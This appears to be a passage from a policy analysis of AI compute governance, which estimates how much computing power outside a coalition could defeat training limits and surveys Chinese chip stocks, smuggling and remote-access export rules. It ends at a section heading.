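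OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a joint voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought the developers might find it hard to agree. Competition law is also an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, listed antitrust among the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown. The companies might want an antitrust exemption before agreeing to anything, so even a voluntary pause might need the government's help.

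### An order from the home government

A government can bind a company whether or not its rivals agree, and sometimes quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would have to disable both models for every customer because it had no quick way to block only foreign nationals. Willison (2026), a programmer who was messaging Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

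The US government had thus withdrawn an American product from customers worldwide in under five hours, faster than any treaty could work, and without asking any other government. For models that run on a company's own servers, a restriction may need the cooperation of only the company's home state.

The order applied to only one company, however. Officials worried that a reported technique for getting around the safeguards could give users access to the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic is right, other companies were still selling much the same ability. Two weeks later, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after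 the company agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters are fairly common for chip exports to China, but that nobody had used one this broadly. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada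 has sued to overturn the order.

Even if the order survives in court, export law is poorly suited to limiting training, and a cap on training would need a new law. Export law controls what reaches foreigners, so a company that trained a larger model in the United States with American staff and kept it there would apparently export nothing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a duty to pace development. A separate bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who supports the bill. This would make a government order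 to restrict a model easier to carry out, but the government would still have to be willing to issue one.

Other governments also have some power over American companies. The European Union can now inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to its market and fine their providers. A developer that wants European customers has to take these powers seriously, but it could still train a dangerous model and use it only inside the company, where automated AI research would take place.

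Orders like the one in June also encourage foreign customers to look for other suppliers. Brookings advises middle powers to keep open-weight models as a fallback in case they lose access to proprietary ones, and notes that Chinese models near the frontier cost very little to obtain. A hospital in Seoul that switched to a downloaded Chinese model would not be affected by the next American order.

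### Chinese developers

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. That share was about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI's low estimate for Anthropic at the time was also about a million. A rule that covered every company except Chinese ones would therefore leave out enough chips to supply a leading developer.

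If American companies are unwilling to fall behind, an agreement among them can gain no more time than their lead over Chinese models, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Whether a restriction can cover only American firms depends on how long the safety work takes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small, although Amodei does not say so outright. If that is right, a law covering a handful of American companies might be sufficient. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. On Lifland's view, the restriction would also have to cover Chinese developers such as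 DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The Chinese companies could sign a voluntary pledge, but they would be as tempted to break it as American companies, and their American rivals could not inspect their data centers without Beijing's permission. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed the July letter, thinks pacing could begin with just two states, the United States and China.

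## How much computing power can be left outside

Any restriction will miss some chips, and how many it can miss depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to stop everyone from building a certain kind of system, the uncovered chips must be too few to build one, however many chips the restriction covers. If the purpose is only to keep outsiders from overtaking the developers who follow the rules, outsiders can have a lot of chips, as long as those developers have many more.

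The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has to pass the absolute test, because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Supporters of an American lead over China care mainly about the relative test. The same amount of computing power outside the agreement can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if the member states keep training larger models, an outsider could cross a fixed line and still be years behind them. But if the members all stop at the line, an outsider that crosses it is immediately ahead.

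### How many chips it takes to cross a line

The absolute test comes down to a short calculation. The outside stock must be smaller than the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run in the time available:

N = T ÷ (s × u × t × g)

Here N is the number of chips, T is the threshold in FLOP, and t is the time available in seconds. The chip's top speed is s, in FLOP per second, and u is utilization, the fraction of that speed that a real training run achieves. The gain in algorithmic efficiency since the members chose the threshold is g, which starts at 1 and reaches 3 when better methods can produce an equally capable model with a third of the operations.

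An H100 running at about 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.26 × 10²² in a year. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would therefore take about 80 chips, and reaching 10²⁷ would take about 79,000. At the 8-bit speed that Scher and colleagues assume, which is 2.5 times higher, 32 chips would reach 10²⁴, and all the other chip counts would shrink in the same proportion.

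Proposals for AI agreements set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which name a limit on training. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the lowest. Another proposal would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban it above 10²⁷.

Calculating the share of computing power that a restriction covers also requires an estimate of the world's chip stock. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips, somewhat more than Stanford HAI's 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has grown at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it is now about 50 million. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* projected growth from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, which implies a similar figure of about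 41 million at the end of 2026.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in a year | Coverage needed, stock of 20 million | Coverage needed, stock of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 99.9996% | 99.9998% |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 99.996% | 99.998% |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 99.96% | 99.98% |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 99.6% | 99.84% |
| 10²⁸ | 790,000 | 96% | 98.4% |
| 10²⁹ | 7.9 million | 60% | 84% |

The coverage needed rises as the world's stock grows, because the number of chips that can cross the line stays the same.

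The time outsiders have to complete a forbidden run depends partly on how quickly the coalition can react. If the coalition could find and stop a run within three months, outsiders would need four times as many chips as they would with a full year, so at 10²⁷ FLOP it could tolerate about 316,000 chips outside instead of 79,000. If nobody disturbed the outsiders for five years, 16,000 chips would be enough. *A Narrow Path* would also limit the speed of any one cluster to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, equal to about 10,000 H100s at full speed. Such a cluster would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a cheating member could not get there quickly with a single legal cluster.

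Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the number of chips that can be left outside. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the tolerable stock at 10²⁷ FLOP falls from 79,000 chips to about 26,000 after one year, 8,800 after two and 325 after five. A training run just below a fixed legal threshold also produces a more capable model each year, so the coalition would have to keep lowering the threshold to get the same protection.

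### What 1 percent allows

One percent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, which could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to New York Times figures that Parekh cites. The missing 1 percent could complete a run of that size in about five months, or in about two months if the world stock were 50 million.

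China's stock is even larger, at about two million H100-equivalents by Feith's figures. Used together, those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁸ in five months. A coalition without China would therefore fail the absolute test at every training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, unless it could stop a Chinese run within days. Many companies own these chips and use them for other work, but even a twentieth of the chips could reach 10²⁷ in less than a year.

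Outsiders may not even need that much. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including training after the initial stage. An outsider with about 7,900 H100s, or 0.04 percent of a stock of 20 million chips, could do a run that large in a year. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed most of them.

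### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that one developer controls all the outside chips and can use them together. Twenty countries with 4,000 H100s each would have 80,000 in total, but none could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year without pooling chips with others. The relevant quantity is therefore the largest group of chips that outsiders could realistically combine.

Training a model on many chips requires fast connections between them, because the chips constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait. If poor networking cut utilization from 40 to 20 percent, the developer would need twice as many chips to finish in the same time. The chips also need enough memory to hold the model and its intermediate results. Before the final training run, a developer has to run many experiments, some of which fail. An outsider with just enough chips to complete the final run in a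 year would therefore take longer than a year to produce a model.

Other omissions cause the formula to underestimate outsiders, who may use 8-bit arithmetic and can start from an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for existing models because of this second possibility.

### MIRI's limits and the small clusters

The MIRI draft would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of any model that existed before the agreement at 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who would check that the code used only permitted methods. Smaller runs would need no approval.

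The limit on further training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using them but can prevent large modifications to them.

The draft would also make owners declare any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and open it to monitoring. Few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 H100s would take two years, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. On the same assumptions, however, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²³ in 73 days. An owner could therefore break the limit on further training with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. This would still be illegal, but the coalition would have to learn about it another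 way, such as from a whistleblower.

Smaller undeclared clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the difference mostly by how data centers get rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled equipment like that on a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But a government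 trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten think the upper end would be difficult.

Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, since reaching it within a year takes about 79,000 chips. They would be unreliable at 10²⁶, where 7,900 chips are enough, and nearly useless at 10²⁴. Member states can also use interviews and police powers to look for small clusters on their own territory, but the coalition could not do this in a non-party. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring declared ones work better at lower thresholds.

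MIRI's low limit still has a purpose. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. If the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, someone could exceed the limit a hundredfold without causing a catastrophe. The absolute test should then use 10²⁷, and the coalition could tolerate 79,000 outside chips instead of 80. But nobody knows where the danger begins, and if algorithms improved threefold a year, even a thousandfold margin would be gone in a little over six years.

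### Scattered chips and home computers

An outsider might avoid large clusters through decentralized training, in which computers in different places train one model together over ordinary network connections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model and used specialized AI chips.

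If a frontier model takes between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest decentralized run used between 10²³ and 10²⁴. That is far below a limit of 10²⁷, but it may already be close to MIRI's limit. At the slower speed, five sites with 16 H100s each could reach a total of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if their connections did not slow them down. The MIRI draft addresses this by treating chips in separate places as one cluster if they work together or have fast enough links. It also counts the chips' memory, so an owner can't avoid the rule by using chips that calculate slowly but hold a lot of data.

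Phones and home computers have little memory and communicate slowly, so hundreds of them can't simply replace an H100 for training. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all phones and computers in the world. According to the post, the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many, but not in secret.

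The total computing power of consumer devices would not double until the mid-2030s unless AI caused an economic boom. Plan A suggests limiting production with tradable permits, or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI, if a doubling seemed likely. People would keep the devices they already own.

Better algorithms could make consumer devices a problem sooner. If the operations needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, training today's frontier model would take 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the world's devices after three years, and 0.02 to 0.04 percent after five. With billions of phones in use, that would still be more than a million devices. Criminals have secretly taken over networks of that size, but training a model on hijacked computers is far harder than sending spam from them. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and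 think it would be wrong to try.

### Keeping outsiders behind

The relative test compares an outsider with the leading developers covered by the restriction. An outsider's effective computing power is roughly its number of chips multiplied by the fraction it devotes to its main project and by the efficiency of its methods. An outsider that stays well below the leaders on this measure is unlikely to overtake them.

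Plan A relies on comparing the computing power left outside the deal with what companies inside it have. It expects to miss 1.5 percent of existing chips, which would be 750,000 H100-equivalents in a stock of 50 million. Those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in less than six weeks, so the plan would fail an absolute test at that threshold. But Plan A expects companies inside the deal to have far more computing power. In one version of its scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, half of which are used for AI research and development. If ten companies shared that half equally, each would have twenty times as many as the secret project.

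A secret project with 100,000 H100s would matter more if everyone else had stopped large training runs. It could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A company with ten million of these chips could perform a hundred times as much, but if the agreement's members had limited their training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, the secret project could do a run more than a thousand times larger than any they allowed.

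One of Plan A's authors used this argument against a proposal to dismantle the chip industry. In the example, governments are still negotiating in 2040 over how to restart AI development, while a secret project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. Its chips could then do the work of one to ten million chips running the old algorithms, and nobody else would be ahead of it.

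A halt like MIRI's would also slow secret projects, though, because they would have to discover most improvements themselves, whereas under Plan A they could copy published ones. Plan A says it isn't obvious which arrangement would handle hidden projects better.

Staying ahead also helps only if a trailing model can't cause a catastrophe by itself. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figure undermines Plan A because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs so few chips that outsiders might be able to use the published algorithms dangerously. Larger clusters inside the deal would keep its members ahead, but this would protect people from a dangerous outside model only if the members could use their better AI to defend against it.

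### Running models instead of training them

A cap on training makes the most sense if a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power used to train it. Developers now get a good deal of additional ability from inference, which doesn't count toward the size of a training run. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, so more computing power per question can produce better answers. Agents carry out long tasks by running a model repeatedly, and a developer with enough chips can run thousands of agents at once.

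Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference harder to draw. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favor the better ones. Generating and scoring the attempts is inference, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that it makes up a large fraction of the work. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but much of it would look to an inspector like an ordinary service answering customers. The draft would let inspectors limit the connections between chips to distinguish training from permitted inference. This works best when training needs much more communication between chips than inference does.

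The chips that train a model can also run many copies of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), while running the model takes about two. If a developer spends a year training a model on 15 trillion tokens, the same chips could process up to 45 trillion the following year, enough for about 28,000 copies to write 50 tokens a second without stopping. Memory often limits how fast models run, so the real number might be only a tenth of that, or about 2,800 copies.

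Even a small cluster can run a leading model, so it is difficult to decide how much computing power outsiders can be allowed to keep for inference. A coalition could more easily limit how many copies of the model outsiders run, by restricting their larger clusters, than ban its use altogether. Alternatively, the coalition could try to keep the model's parameters away from them. Plan A takes this second approach by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030, but it would not search for existing ones.

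Scher and colleagues designed their draft mainly to prevent training. They accept that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. They apply the same reasoning to AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could make up for a shortage of chips by finding better algorithms. The coverage a restriction needs therefore depends on when it begins. It has to include the clusters that could train such a model and, if one already exists, also the clusters that could run it, unless its parameters are secure.

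Counting chips in H100-equivalents can also give a wrong estimate of how much inference outsiders can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI put growth at 4.6-fold for capacity to run agents and 2.6-fold for arithmetic capacity. These figures imply that each unit of arithmetic capacity could support about 77 percent more agent work, on average, than a year earlier. If this came mostly from newer chips with more and faster memory, an outsider with old chips would have a smaller share of the world's capacity to run agents than its H100-equivalents suggest, and one with the newest chips would have a larger share.

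*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a rule on how companies divide their computing power, rather than on the size of a training run. Each company would record what its chips were doing and publish the results. In one example, a company cuts the share it uses to make AI more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers. The rule would cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run, while allowing the company to keep selling its models.

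Dean and Larsen accept that basic records would be too easy to manipulate, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that meant 6 percent of a company's chips, it would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI, based on its use at the end of 2025. Those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under a year, so an error of that size would defeat an absolute limit at that level, though it would matter much less for a rule that only slows companies down. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is more skeptical of broad measures, arguing that checking a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, is not enough to detect covert development.

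A rule on how companies use their chips would also slow only the companies that followed it. If OpenAI made the change in Dean and Larsen's example, it would cut the computing power it spends on improving its models from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 340,000. A Chinese project could match that lower amount with about a sixth of the chips in China.

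## Where AI chips are, who owns them and who uses them

The calculations so far put the chips in China at about two million H100-equivalents. Published estimates of China's computing power run from about one million to nearly five million, mainly because they count different things. If an American company owns a chip in a Malaysian data center and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, that chip counts as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Smuggled chips are harder to count because the people who trade them keep them out of official records.

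### What each estimate counts

The national shares given earlier, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 for the United States and about 10 percent for China, come from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection, includes the chips China makes itself in the Chinese share.

Customs officials do not record AI chips separately, so estimates of where the chips are based on trade data are uncertain. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* measures AI trade with three customs categories that include servers and graphics processors. These categories also include goods unrelated to AI and miss some AI products. Countries may also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, the United States recorded more than twice as much arriving from Taiwan in one of the categories as Taiwan recorded sending there, but the two countries'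 totals for all three categories combined differed by only about 3 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned a much smaller share, just over 5 percent, at the end of 2025. It starts with estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, then divides those chips among owners using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. This leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. The estimates are fairly rough even for a large American company. The range for the chips Google designed for itself is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

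ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents, wherever the chips are and however they were obtained, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 percent of the world's total of about 20 million. A companion article instead estimated how much computing power China's models would need for training and for serving users, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right to within a factor of ten, which is a much wider margin than the stated range.

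An older estimate counts only large clusters. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15 percent. Its database draws on reports about individual sites and includes only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, so a handful of new sites can change a country's share considerably. When Federal Reserve staff added up the clusters in Epoch AI's data for July 2025, the United States had 69 percent, China 18 percent, the European Union 4 percent and everyone else 10 percent. Additions in that month alone had raised the American share from about 64 percent.

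| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts as China's | Method | Main source of error | Why it differs from ChinaTalk's 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership, end of 2025 | No national total | Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | Chip sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates | Incomplete disclosure by buyers | Omits smaller Chinese designers (1 point), smuggled chips (2) and rented chips (5) |
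| Epoch AI, location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones | Customs records and domestic production | Customs categories that mix AI chips with other goods | Omits chips rented abroad (5 points) |
| ChinaTalk, access, through 2025 | No national total | 14% (range 9 to 24%) | All chips that Chinese companies can use | Separate estimates for each source of chips | Smuggling and rentals | |
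| Epoch AI, large clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Known large clusters in China | Reports on individual sites | Covers 10 to 20% of world capacity | Earlier date and a small, uneven sample |

The first three estimates fit together well. In ChinaTalk's count, legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents and Huawei's chips to about 700,000. Together they make up almost 6 percent of the world total, close to Epoch AI's ownership figure. Chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers add about 200,000, and smuggled chips another 450,000. That brings the total inside China to 1.8 million, or 9 percent, which is close to the customs-based estimate. Chinese companies rent the remaining million or so abroad.

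The customs-based estimate may not include every smuggled chip, and it covers a somewhat different period, so part of the agreement could be coincidence. The date of an estimate matters because the market is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China's share of ownership has fallen over time, which helps explain why the May 2025 count gives it a larger share.

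China's government has also published a figure for the country's AI computing power. An official speech, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, put it at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, where one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second. That equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit.

All these totals probably understate how well China can run models. Before April 2025, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed to comply with American export controls. The H20 does arithmetic slowly, so ChinaTalk counts all of them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But it has a lot of fast memory and may be better than an H100 at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that use, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. The total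 could also be too high, because Huawei's chips may not perform as well in practice as their specifications suggest.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Feith cited this estimate to the Senate. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and similar to what xAI had at the time. At the upper end of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of the AI computing power inside China.

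Public allegations of chip diversion to China cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The true figure could in principle be lower, because courts have not ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that employees of a server maker diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as having arrived. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the total is above 300,000, since many cases never come to light. Epoch's model uses a range of 10 to 80 percent for the share of diverted chips that investigators have found, and this uncertainty explains much of the wide range in its estimate.

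ChinaTalk's median is lower than Epoch AI's, at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Their estimates of the number of chips are closer, at 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's newer, faster models. Both estimates are sensitive to new evidence. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the server maker's case became public. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, warns that its findings from six months of government records almost certainly understate the true volume.

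Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the server maker's case, $3.2 billion, the size of the gap, would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a quarter of the median estimate. Some of the gap could arise because the two countries classify goods differently, as the United States and Taiwan do, but the sixfold difference is much larger than the one between American and Taiwanese records. Some of these chips may also be among the publicly alleged cases.

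There is no comparable estimate for 2026. Smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because the United States stopped sales of the H20 for several months. Investigators have since disrupted several large operations, and the United States has allowed some sales again, both of which could reduce smuggling.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies probably get more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that they can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than from any other source. Southeast Asia accounts for the largest share. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. The estimate also includes data centers in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia, plus an allowance for unreported rentals.

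That allowance is partly a guess, because cloud companies have not published what share of their computing power serves companies based in China. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers, and none would say. Smaller cloud companies are even harder to study. If most of the rented chips are outside the United States, Chinese companies could be using around a quarter of the computing power outside the United States and China.

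Distance does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large-scale training at a single large site. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with one another, and a developer in Beijing can send instructions and collect the finished model from far away. A ChinaTalk article doubts that such training is possible, citing the time signals take to travel between China and the data centers. A reader of the article disagreed on similar grounds to those above and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Distance would matter more if a developer tried to combine chips in Malaysia with chips in China for one training run.

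Until November 2026, this kind of renting was generally legal because American export controls did not cover it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still in Congress at the end of July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described such access as lawful.

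### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department then restricted rentals without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

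The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), or about 760 H100s. At the slower speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about a century to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, about a year to reach 10²⁵, and less than six weeks to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. The rule could therefore do a lot to prevent Chinese companies from training the largest models on rented chips, but little to support a limit as low as MIRI's.

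The limit applies to each data center, or to a group of data centers that share work over a network as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide for the law firm's clients, advises companies with several sites to check whether the government would count them together. The rule also applies if a data center receives its chips for a permitted purpose and later serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

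A data center that already serves such customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." Officials will consider each application separately, so the rule is not a ban. If they refused every application and all foreign rentals stopped, the computing power available to Chinese companies would fall from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or from 14 to 9 percent of the world total. The actual reduction will probably be smaller. The rule controls exports, so it apparently doesn't prevent Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States.

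It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to decide what to show people. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power for this, and the same chips may also be able to train language models. To enforce the exemption, officials would need to know how the chips are used as well as who has rented them.

The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department thinks chips are likely to be diverted. American companies can still send chips to their own data centers there without these country licenses if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). But they would need a license under the other part of the rule if those data centers served Chinese customers above the threshold.

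The rule's legal basis is somewhat uncertain. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the status of existing data centers "contestable." IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the department needs clearer authority over cloud computing and that the Senate version of the bill defines cloud services too narrowly. The department is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could change the rule afterwards.

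### Which figure answers which question

A government that wants to recall existing chips, or move them to monitored buildings, needs to know where they are. The customs-based shares are the best guide, since a government can order the owners of chips on its own territory to act but needs other governments' help with the rest. The 5 percent ownership figure would be misleading here because it leaves out more than a third of the chips that ChinaTalk places inside China.

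By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips provide a little over a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and there are 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. Suppliers could cut off the rented chips, but those in China would keep working. Refusing to sell new chips would reduce China's share of the world total without reducing its stock. If the world total grew 2.6-fold in a year and China's stock stayed the same, its share would fall from 9 to 3.5 percent. That would help other countries stay ahead, but China would still have enough chips to cross a fixed line such as 10²⁷ FLOP.

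For monitoring, the range of the estimates matters more than the median. Suppose China agreed to declare all its chips but left out the smuggled ones. By Epoch AI's estimate, the undeclared stock could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower number is more than three times the 79,000 that could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Inspectors would therefore need better information than the public estimates to judge whether a declaration was complete.

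American officials may already have better estimates, and the November rule should give them more information. Data centers that apply for licenses will have to identify the large clusters they rent to Chinese companies, and exporters will have to report on American companies' chips in the five listed countries. A Senate bill would also require officials to assess China's chips, data centers and computing capacity every year for three years, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). ChinaTalk also wants cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

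Whose consent a restriction needs depends on who can give orders to the people using the chips. Beijing can regulate the chips on its territory and could also forbid Chinese companies to train certain models on chips rented abroad. Its agreement could bring up to 14 percent of the world's computing power under a restriction. Without China's consent, about 9 or 10 percent would remain outside even if every other country joined and stopped the rentals. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP can work only if no more than 0.4 percent of computing power remains outside.

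## What China can make for itself

If every other country stopped selling AI chips to China, China's stock would still grow, because Chinese companies make their own. Huawei designs the Ascend series, which has the largest market share of any Chinese AI chip. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) makes the processors, and CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is starting to make the high-bandwidth memory that the processors need. How long other countries can limit China's supply by refusing to sell depends on how soon these companies can do without foreign machines and parts.

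### Printing machines

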